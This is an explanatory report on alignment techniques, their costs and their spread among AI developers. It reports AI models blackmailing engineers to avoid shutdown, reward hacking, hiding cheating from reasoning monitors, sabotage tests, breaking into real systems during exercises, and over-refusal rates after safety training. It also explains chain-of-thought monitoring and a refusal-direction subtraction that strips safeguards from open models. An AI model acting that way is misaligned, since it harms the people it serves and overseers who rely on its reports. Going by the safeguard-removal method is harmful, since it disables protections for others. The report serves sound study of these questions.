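Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models, trained on artificial examples based on written rules, that watch another model's conversations and block any that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the main model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. At that rate,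 a service handling 100 million conversations a day would refuse 380,000 more, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which adds a larger classifier that reads the answer together with the question. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

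An intermediate version cost about 50% more to run than the old system, and the final version cost one-fortieth as much as the intermediate one. If the old system added 23.7% to running costs, the new one adds roughly 0.9% (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40), though this is only an estimate because the systems guarded different models. According to the investment platform LongPort, Amodei put the increase at about 5% in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so some of Anthropic's products may still have been using more expensive classifiers.

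The lower overhead didn't weaken the protection. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single method that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Christiano's second approach worked here as hoped, since Anthropic took about a year to reduce the tax to a level that hardly any developer could call prohibitive. B could copy the two-stage design from the paper, but it would have to train its own probe, because a probe is specific to the inner workings of one model.

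The classifiers cover a narrow range of dangers, and a developer loses more customers with broader limits. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described them as two forms of one model with different safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A legitimate vaccine researcher may therefore not get help that the model could easily give, and may go to a competitor with looser limits.

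### What safety training does to reasoning

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason through problems step by step. They trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe answers, going through them five times. The answers in one set of examples, DirectRefusal, contained brief reasoning and a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning before the final answer.

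Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on three math and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered the average score to 32.5%, below what the model scored before it learned to reason. Training with SafeChain lowered the score only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. Each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so lost ability was almost the only drawback.

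The cost also depended on which developer's model was trained. Huang and colleagues repeated the SafeChain training on two other models that started from the same base but learned to reason from different data.

| Model | Science test, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% → 54.6% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

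DeepSeek32B lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected this was because the SafeChain examples came from another DeepSeek model and resembled DeepSeek32B's own outputs. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer. If A's alignment data suits A's models in the same way, A may honestly report a negligible tax even though the tax may be large for B.

These experiments were crude because they added safety training at the end and did nothing to protect the model's other abilities. Researchers have since tried to protect them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that freezes the parameters most important to reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that remedies reduced the loss of ability but still left a slight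 one.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to eliminating it. At each step of training, they calculate one direction in which to change the parameters to improve safety, *s*, and another to improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, they remove the part of *s* that works against *r*:

corrected *s* = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*, whenever *s*·*r* < 0

For example, if *s* is (3, −2) and *r* is (0, 1), the safety step would move the model two units backwards in reasoning. The correction changes *s* to (3, 0), which keeps the safety gain and removes the loss in reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, but on a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 while general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

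But the model also refused far more harmless requests. On tests made of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the training raised its refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless questions lowered the rate to 22.3%, but also lowered safety by a few points. The test questions are deliberately tricky, so ordinary customers would meet fewer refusals. The excellent reasoning scores seem to belong to the version without the extra training, because its safety scores match. Sun and colleagues had largely exchanged one part of the alignment tax for another, which a developer that looks only at mathematics scores would miss.

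### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior requires developers to refrain from rewarding the model for how that reasoning looks. Leading models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. Developers usually reward only the result, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, and plans to cheat often appear there in plain words. In one experiment, OpenAI gave an agent partly finished programs and told it to make all the tests pass. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests.

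A developer that has such a monitor will be tempted to lower the reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The model could then protect its reward by giving up cheating, or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. In the second case, the training has removed the evidence that the monitor relies on. The technique is therefore to read the reasoning but never train on it. A follows this rule as long as its monitor grades only the finished programs. The monitor would catch more cheating if it could also read the reasoning, and A gives that up by following the rule.

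In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and several outside groups argued for protecting this source of information. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may be informative. Models often think out loud by habit, and on hard enough tasks they have to, because in the usual design they can only carry a long series of steps forward through the written text. The second reason is more reassuring, since a model can drop a habit, but it doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes, and it doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought.

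The paper asked developers to measure how informative the reasoning remains, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. It did not ask for a ban. The researchers wrote it in a personal capacity, so it did not commit their employers to anything.

A developer that follows the rule gives up rewarding shorter reasoning, which would make a model cheaper to run, and grading each step, which could teach it tasks whose results are hard to check. A cautious developer might have to turn down some new designs that let a model reason in internal numbers without writing anything, even if they were more capable. Training the reasoning directly might also make models safer, and Korbak and colleagues thought a developer could reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

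SAVeR² grades the model's reasoning, so it gives some idea of what a developer loses by following the rule against doing so. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for analysing danger in the reasoning, the model's score on one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 98.4 to 89.6. Its score on a test of the reasoning fell much further, from 78.0 to 52.1. The first drop is a real loss of safety, but the second is harder to interpret, because a model rewarded for writing about danger will do so whether or not this guides its behaviour. Two of the remaining rewards also depended on the reasoning, so following the rule completely might lower the scores further.

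Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, reported in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 too, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. Redwood estimated that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

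That cost is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, so it doesn't explain the failure. Redwood Research guessed that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also noted that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning to argue that its models were safe, which made protecting that reasoning a lower priority.

OpenAI had more reason to be careful, since *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy. Redwood's earlier post had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping to the rule. OpenAI then built a system to detect violations and found some in its past training, including in 1.5% of the attempts in the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. The company found that access to the reasoning had no easily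 measured effect on the rewards and that its measure of how informative the reasoning was had stayed fairly constant.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the incident. The remaining concern is about rare events. If the model revealed a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and lost reward each time, it could learn to stop revealing the goal while the overall measure hardly changed. The reviewer also warned that avoiding direct training on the reasoning may not be enough, because rewarding polished answers can change the reasoning too, and new models may inherit habits from older models whose outputs they learn from.

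An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer follows this rule. A model trained to make its reasoning look innocent may appear better behaved than one whose reasoning was left alone, so a developer that follows the rule can look worse than one that breaks it. Tests can help, and OpenAI made checking easier for everyone else by releasing many of its own in April 2026.

### Whether adoption pays

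A firm can know exactly what a technique costs and still make a choice that is bad for the world. Suppose a technique costs a firm $1 billion a year and cuts its yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the firm $50 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. All these figures are invented. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the technique, *L* is the firm's loss and *k* is the yearly cost, the technique pays for the firm only if:

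(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *k*

The firm would gain 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is less than the $1 billion cost, so it declines to adopt the technique. Outsiders would have gained 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year. The world loses a benefit worth about fifty times the cost because almost all of it would go to people who don't make the decision.

Liability would change this. If the firm had to pay for a share *f* of outsiders' losses, its expected gain in billions of dollars would be 0.01 × (50 + 5,000*f*), which exceeds the cost once *f* is more than 1%. Conscience would have the same effect without any law if managers counted every dollar of other people's losses as more than one cent of their own.

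| Change | Firm's yearly gain | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Decline |
| Firm pays 2% of outsiders' losses | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Adopt |
| Safer model earns $0.7 billion more from customers | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Adopt |
| Technique becomes cheaper | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Adopt |
| Firm pays 0.5% of outsiders' losses, earns $0.1 billion more, and technique becomes slightly cheaper | $0.85 billion | $0.8 billion | Adopt |

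Liability gives the firm no reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. If the accident's first $50 billion in damages bankrupts the firm, a court can't collect any more. Customer demand is unlikely to supply the extra $700 million, because a lower chance of catastrophe attracts few customers, unlike everyday reliability.

A cheaper technique avoids both problems. Suppose the $1 billion were the computing cost of a filter. If the firm could reduce it as much as Anthropic seems to have reduced the cost of its classifiers, it would fall to about $40 million, and the firm would adopt the filter out of self-interest alone. But an accident at a smaller firm could still cost everyone else $5 trillion. If that firm had only $5 billion of its own to lose, it would gain just $50 million a year from the same cut in risk, so even $40 million would be close to the most it would be willing to pay.

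A firm that underestimates its own risk will also pay too little. If it believes the technique would cut its risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it will see a gain of only $50 million. Dung and Mai list unwillingness or inability to pay among the conditions that can make many techniques fail at once. Firms are often advised to use several safeguards in case one fails, but this gives no protection if a firm rejects them all because of their cost.

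### Why a free technique may go unused

By this calculation, any firm should adopt a technique that costs nothing and reduces its risk even slightly. In practice, some wouldn't, because they hadn't heard of it or lacked the staff to test and install it. Even a well-staffed company can overlook a precaution that takes little work. The missing check at Anthropic would have taken two people about a week, but someone had to be responsible for thinking of it.

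Distrust can be reasonable too. SafeChain reported that training on its data made models safer and could improve their reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues then found that the same training made reasoning worse on every test they tried with their main model. An engineer at B who had read both papers would have good reason to wait for a third study before adopting the method.

Even a trustworthy result may apply only to the developer that produced it. Suppose B's managers accept that a technique costs A nothing, but think it has a one-in-four chance of damaging B's next model and costing $3 billion in lost sales. Their expected cost is $750 million, more than the $500 million they expect to gain from lower risk. B could find out more by trying the technique on a small model, but the result may not carry over to a production model. The method that Anthropic's agents discovered worked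 on small models but showed no gain in production.

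## Which techniques competitors have adopted

Developers have had the same doubts about earlier alignment techniques as B's managers have about A's, but they still adopted some of those techniques. The best evidence of adoption is a company's own account of how it trained a released model, especially if it credits the inventor. Similar behaviour in two companies' models is much weaker evidence, because the companies may have produced it in different ways, but outsiders often have little other evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time, on 100 measures of openness. Several measures were made stricter, and companies' scores fell.

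### Human feedback

RLHF, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its answers, has spread further than any other alignment technique. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip but easy to recognise one, so a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better clip about 900 times. The researchers then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. If the reward model gives two clips the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

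*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point advantage gives 73%. The robot then practised by trial and error, with the reward model's scores as its rewards, so 900 human choices could guide far more than 900 attempts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback had little commercial use for more than four years after it was introduced. Then OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022, and its competitors followed. In April 2022, Anthropic described an assistant it had trained with human feedback. In July 2023, Meta reported using the technique to train Llama 2, for which it had collected more than a million comparisons. Alibaba reported using it for Qwen in September 2023, and Google for Gemini in December, 23 months after InstructGPT. These reports are strong evidence of adoption because each company was describing its own training.

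The effects of RLHF's spread are harder to judge. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, reviewed its effects in 2023 and judged them positive overall, partly because more ambitious alignment methods build on it. Some critics blamed RLHF for speeding up the AI race. Christiano replied that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well for the products of the time. He also thought that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful. If he was right, its adoption is stronger evidence of what companies want than of whether they learn from one another.

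RLHF also stopped being enough once models became agents. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was ordinary RLHF on conversations, with no examples of the model using software tools. Claude 4 behaved well in conversation, but when tested as an agent in fictional scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Other companies' models did similar things, so a technique used across the industry can leave every developer with the same gap.

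### Written principles

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers but don't tell the model why one is better. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares further pairs of answers using the principles, replacing much of the human labour in RLHF.

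In September 2022, DeepMind published Sparrow, a research model trained to follow 23 written rules. Anthropic included principles inspired by those rules in the first constitution it published for Claude, in May 2023. It openly credited DeepMind, which leading developers rarely do for a competitor.

OpenAI published its own rules, the Model Spec, in May 2024. That December it described *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety rules and trains it to work out how they apply before it answers. OpenAI knew of Anthropic's earlier method, since it compared the two, but it seems to have developed the idea further rather than copied it. Anthropic's original version used the principles mainly to help produce training data, and the model did not have to recall them when it answered.

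DeepSeek's case is clearer. In its V3 model report, also from December 2024, the company wrote that it had used "the constitutional AI approach", cited Anthropic's paper and credited the method with much better results on open-ended questions. A Chinese developer had adopted an American competitor's alignment technique two years after publication, apparently without the inventor's help. But DeepSeek used the technique to improve answers that no automatic test can score. Its principles may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's, since a company can use the same procedure to train in almost any values.

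Meanwhile, the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 spends much more space than its earlier one explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that explanations help. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

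Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked even better for its size. With 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result of 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

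B could copy much of this, because Anthropic published the steps and B can write its own constitution, but it might not get the same results. Anthropic also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites another group's tests in which the effects of a similar method often did not survive further training.

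### Asking for the cheating

Telling a trained model not to cheat can be surprisingly ineffective. In results reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model cheated on a programming task 80% of the time under the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

In *inoculation prompting*, a developer whose training examples contain cheating adds an instruction to cheat, such as a request to write a program that only passes the test. The model can then learn to cheat when instructed, which makes it less likely to learn cheating as a habit. Customers later use the model without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four settings where the training examples taught a useful skill along with a bad habit. The models learned less of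 the habit and nearly as much of the skill. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training were generally better at preventing the model from learning it.

Those experiments used fixed examples. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model produces its own examples during training, and a model that learns to cheat can also start to behave worse in unrelated ways. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that inoculation could prevent these wider effects, and that it was using the technique to train Claude.

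Outside researchers have had mixed results with inoculation. Jose and Stastny trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat were also more willing to commit blackmail or frame a colleague, but models trained with an inoculating instruction were about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced the cheating itself "only partially and inconsistently".

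The technique can also speed up cheating during training, and Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes made models more willing to obey harmful requests. The developer must know in advance which bad behavior to name.

There is no good public evidence that a competitor uses inoculation on its products. A developer can adopt it with almost no work, by adding a sentence or two to its training instructions, so OpenAI or Alibaba could have started months ago without anyone outside the company noticing.

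### Tests for misalignment

Tests are easier to track because companies often publish the results. Developers usually release a model with a *system card*, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. By February 2026, the assessment in Claude Opus 4.6's system card covered cheating, the ability to sabotage work and the ability to recognise tests (Anthropic, 2026).

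OpenAI was running alignment tests on Anthropic's models within three months of the first assessment, as part of the August 2025 exchange between the two companies. According to VentureBeat, both companies used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can secretly sabotage its work. Claude models were better at subtle sabotage. The exchange shows that the companies used the same tool, but not that either made a release depend on the results.

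Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of an audit. One model plays the users and invents the situations, the model under test responds over many turns, and a third model scores the transcript for deception and other faults. Jose and Stastny adapted Petri for their experiment, using 101 of its 173 starting scenarios. A developer with few alignment researchers could also adapt it much faster than it could build such a tool.

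Outsiders can also run the tests on models from a company that hasn't adopted them. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of misbehaving agents on models from six developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Customers can learn something about a careless developer's models from such results, but only the developer can retrain those models.

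A shared test could also help B find a fix that A never published. Anthropic had Claude train models by itself to do better on public alignment benchmarks, and B could give its own agents the same kind of target. But the agents might fix only what the test measures. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling its blackmail test, and the model then hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

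A developer that adopts a competitor's tests will miss the same problems those tests miss. After its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added an exercise that the model cannot solve without leaving the permitted area. A developer still using the older tests would also get no warning of such severe misalignment.

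### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised governments to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published one that month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with frameworks.

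Frameworks spread quickly among the leading companies, perhaps because a company can publish one without changing its models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts assess nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but some of these lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. Four of the five companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

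Zhipu and the French developer Mistral also signed the promise in Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu had not published a framework, and the institute was still advising Mistral to publish a full one.

### Whether better products explain the pattern

| Technique | Origin | Documented adopters | Time to adoption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
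| Human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Google | 4½ years to InstructGPT, then 3 to 23 months to competitors | Strong: companies described their own training |
| Written principles | Anthropic, December 2022 | DeepSeek; OpenAI with a related method | 24 months for both | Strong for DeepSeek, weaker for OpenAI |
| Inoculation prompting | Two research groups, October 2025 | Anthropic | About a month; no known competitor after 14 months | One company's statement |
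| Detailed misalignment tests | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI; Alibaba in part | 3 months to the joint exercise | Good for testing, weak for any effect on releases |
| Safety frameworks | METR and Anthropic, 2023 | Twelve developers | 3 months for OpenAI, 17 for Meta | Strong for publication, weak for practice |

The training methods fit the common expectation that alignment techniques spread when they also make a better product. RLHF turned a text predictor into an assistant that people would pay for. Written principles reduced the need for human raters and improved DeepSeek's answers. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a model trained with inoculation cheated as much as before but was less dangerous in other ways, an improvement few customers would notice.

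The comparison is unfair to inoculation, though, because it has had less time to spread. In August 2018, fourteen months after the backflip experiment, no important commercial product used RLHF either. Five cases are also too few to settle much, and they include only techniques whose adoption left a public record. Companies have more reason to announce a technique that improves their product, so techniques that don't may have spread further than the record shows.

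Safety frameworks are the clear exception, because at least twelve developers wrote one even though the frameworks don't improve a model. Government pressure is the most likely reason. Meta's timing suggests this, and the Future of Life Institute connected the fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. So far, companies seem to have changed how they train their models for commercial benefit, and to have responded to political pressure mostly by changing what they publish.

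Some of the apparent spread is probably independent invention. Two groups worked on inoculation prompting at the same time and both published it in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, proposed the name that both now use. DeepMind and Anthropic published their methods for written rules within three months of each other. Secrecy is less of a concern if firms can invent the same techniques independently, but this is less reassuring where a firm does little alignment research.

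People also carry techniques with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback while at OpenAI. Jan Leike, another co-author, was then at DeepMind. He later moved to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. These moves can make it hard to tell whether Anthropic adopted RLHF from a competitor at all. Staff moves explain much less about DeepSeek's use of RLHF, since DeepSeek cited the published paper.

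The newest evidence on cheating is just as hard to interpret. In early December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. One company may have learned from the other, but they may well have solved the problem separately, since customers of both had complained about it and both employ people who could fix it.

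### Where adoption is thin

The Future of Life Institute's grades cover much more than the five techniques, but they are the best guide to which companies do this kind of work. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the December scores come from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
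|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The average for the top three companies barely changed, going from 2.35 to 2.32. The average for the other five companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84, even though Meta improved. If techniques were spreading steadily from the leaders, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened. The institute added two measures to the July edition, on harmful incidents and military use, which may explain part of the fall.

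Existential safety, which includes technical alignment research and plans for controlling very advanced AI, was the weakest area for every developer, so even the leaders have a limited amount for competitors to adopt.

Among the American companies, Meta published more detail about the risks it looks for, including losing control of a model, and now pays outsiders who find flaws that could have catastrophic results. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI's framework sets thresholds but has no procedure connecting them to decisions about releasing a model.

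The Chinese companies differ more than their grades suggest. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Zhipu built some safety research into its products and has arrangements for responding to incidents. DeepSeek got an F overall, although it is the clearest case of a competitor adopting Anthropic's work on written principles. It adopted the part that improved its answers, but the institute found little sign of the tests and policies that Anthropic uses with it.

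None of the three has published a framework, and the institute thought the credit they got in that area mostly reflected Chinese regulation. It called leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". That judgement is severe, because the companies may be obeying rules that American companies don't face, and regulation can also make a company careful.

The grades are also limited because they average experts' opinions, which were based on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire. The panel judged the other four companies on public material alone, so it may have missed precautions they keep private.

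Direct tests also show large differences in models' safeguards, so some developers aren't using effective safeguards that already exist. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. DeepSeek has released newer models since, but *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026), an announcement by a non-profit research group, described a hundredfold difference between the safeguards of leading models.

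### What users can undo

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral all release open-weight models, as Meta has done with Llama. An alignment technique that these developers adopt determines how a model behaves at release but has much less effect on how it behaves afterwards.

Safety training changes some of a model's parameters so that it refuses, for example, to help make a weapon. Somebody who has the parameters can change them back by training the model on examples in which it complies. This usually takes far less work than building the model. Huang and colleagues added safety training in minutes, and there is no obvious reason why removing it should take much longer. Separate filters don't help either, because users who run the model on their own machines can leave them out.

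Some users don't even need to train. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in the numbers a model computes as it works. If *x* is a list of those numbers and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, a user can remove the refusal with:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*r*) *r*

This is the same kind of subtraction that Sun and colleagues used to protect reasoning from safety training. Users can write the change permanently into the model's parameters. The model then answers most requests it used to refuse, with little loss of ability.

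Users can also damage alignment by accident. Jose and Stastny taught Llama 3.3 to cheat almost every time, and made it more willing to do harm elsewhere, in only 24 training steps of four problems each. They did this deliberately, but a company could accidentally get the same result by retraining an open model on its own badly designed programming tasks.

Users are more likely to remove some alignment advances than others from an open-weight model. If C adopted A's fix for cheating, most people who downloaded C's model would want to keep the fix, because they want programs that work. They have a reason to remove only the limits that stop them from doing what they want. An open-weight developer can therefore do fairly well at passing on alignment that serves the user, but it can do little to protect other people from a determined user.

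The most durable safeguard developers now have is to leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on weapons, out of the training data. A user can then give the model that knowledge only by finding the material and teaching it. But a developer has to decide to filter the data before training begins, so a method that arrives a month before release is too late for that model. Filtering out dangerous material also doesn't address a model that has learned to deceive people.

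### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the resulting consensus. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them and are more accountable if they don't.

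The statement includes no count, so "many" could mean most incidents or a large minority. The best example in the document is sexual imagery, including apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Researchers already know a good deal about filtering such material out of training data and detecting it afterwards, so a developer whose model makes these pictures can't plausibly blame a lack of research. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove.

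The break-ins during security exercises also had a simple remedy. Disconnecting the test environments from the internet would have protected the strangers whose systems Claude models entered, but it would not have made the models better aligned. The participants in Singapore agreed that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks, so a careless developer has no finished method to adopt from anyone for those risks.

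## How less careful rivals change a careful developer's behaviour

A developer that ignores an alignment advance can also weaken the safeguards of developers that adopt it. If one developer sells a capable model with few limits, a more careful developer's stricter limits drive some customers to that rival and prevent less harm, since anyone the careful developer refuses can get the same help from the rival. Some leading companies have already described in their safety frameworks what they may do in that situation.

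### Permission to lower safeguards

A *competitor-relative clause* lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025 and that at least six of the frameworks contained some version of the idea.

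A clause in Anthropic's May 2025 framework applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the extra risk from its own models would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it.

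OpenAI set more conditions in April 2025. It may adjust its own safeguards only after it has "rigorously confirmed" that a rival has a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to show that it is.

Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September, but it can still lower the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

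Meta's highest danger threshold covers a model only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means an equally dangerous model from another company could keep Meta's model below the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools, which in Microsoft's case include open-weight models.

Clauses that let a developer loosen its safety limits if its rivals are less careful have spread faster than most alignment techniques. They are easy to adopt, because they only permit a company to do less. Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, let the company loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic adopted a broader clause in October 2024, and five other companies had some version of it by April 2025. They may not have copied it from Anthropic, because most of them were writing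 or revising their frameworks around the same time, near a summit in February 2025.

### Why matching a rival can add risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on *marginal risk*, which is how much a model adds to the danger that already exists. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a less careful developer's model, a careful developer's refusal protects almost nobody. Williams and colleagues found this approach intuitively reasonable but doubted that companies could apply it reliably.

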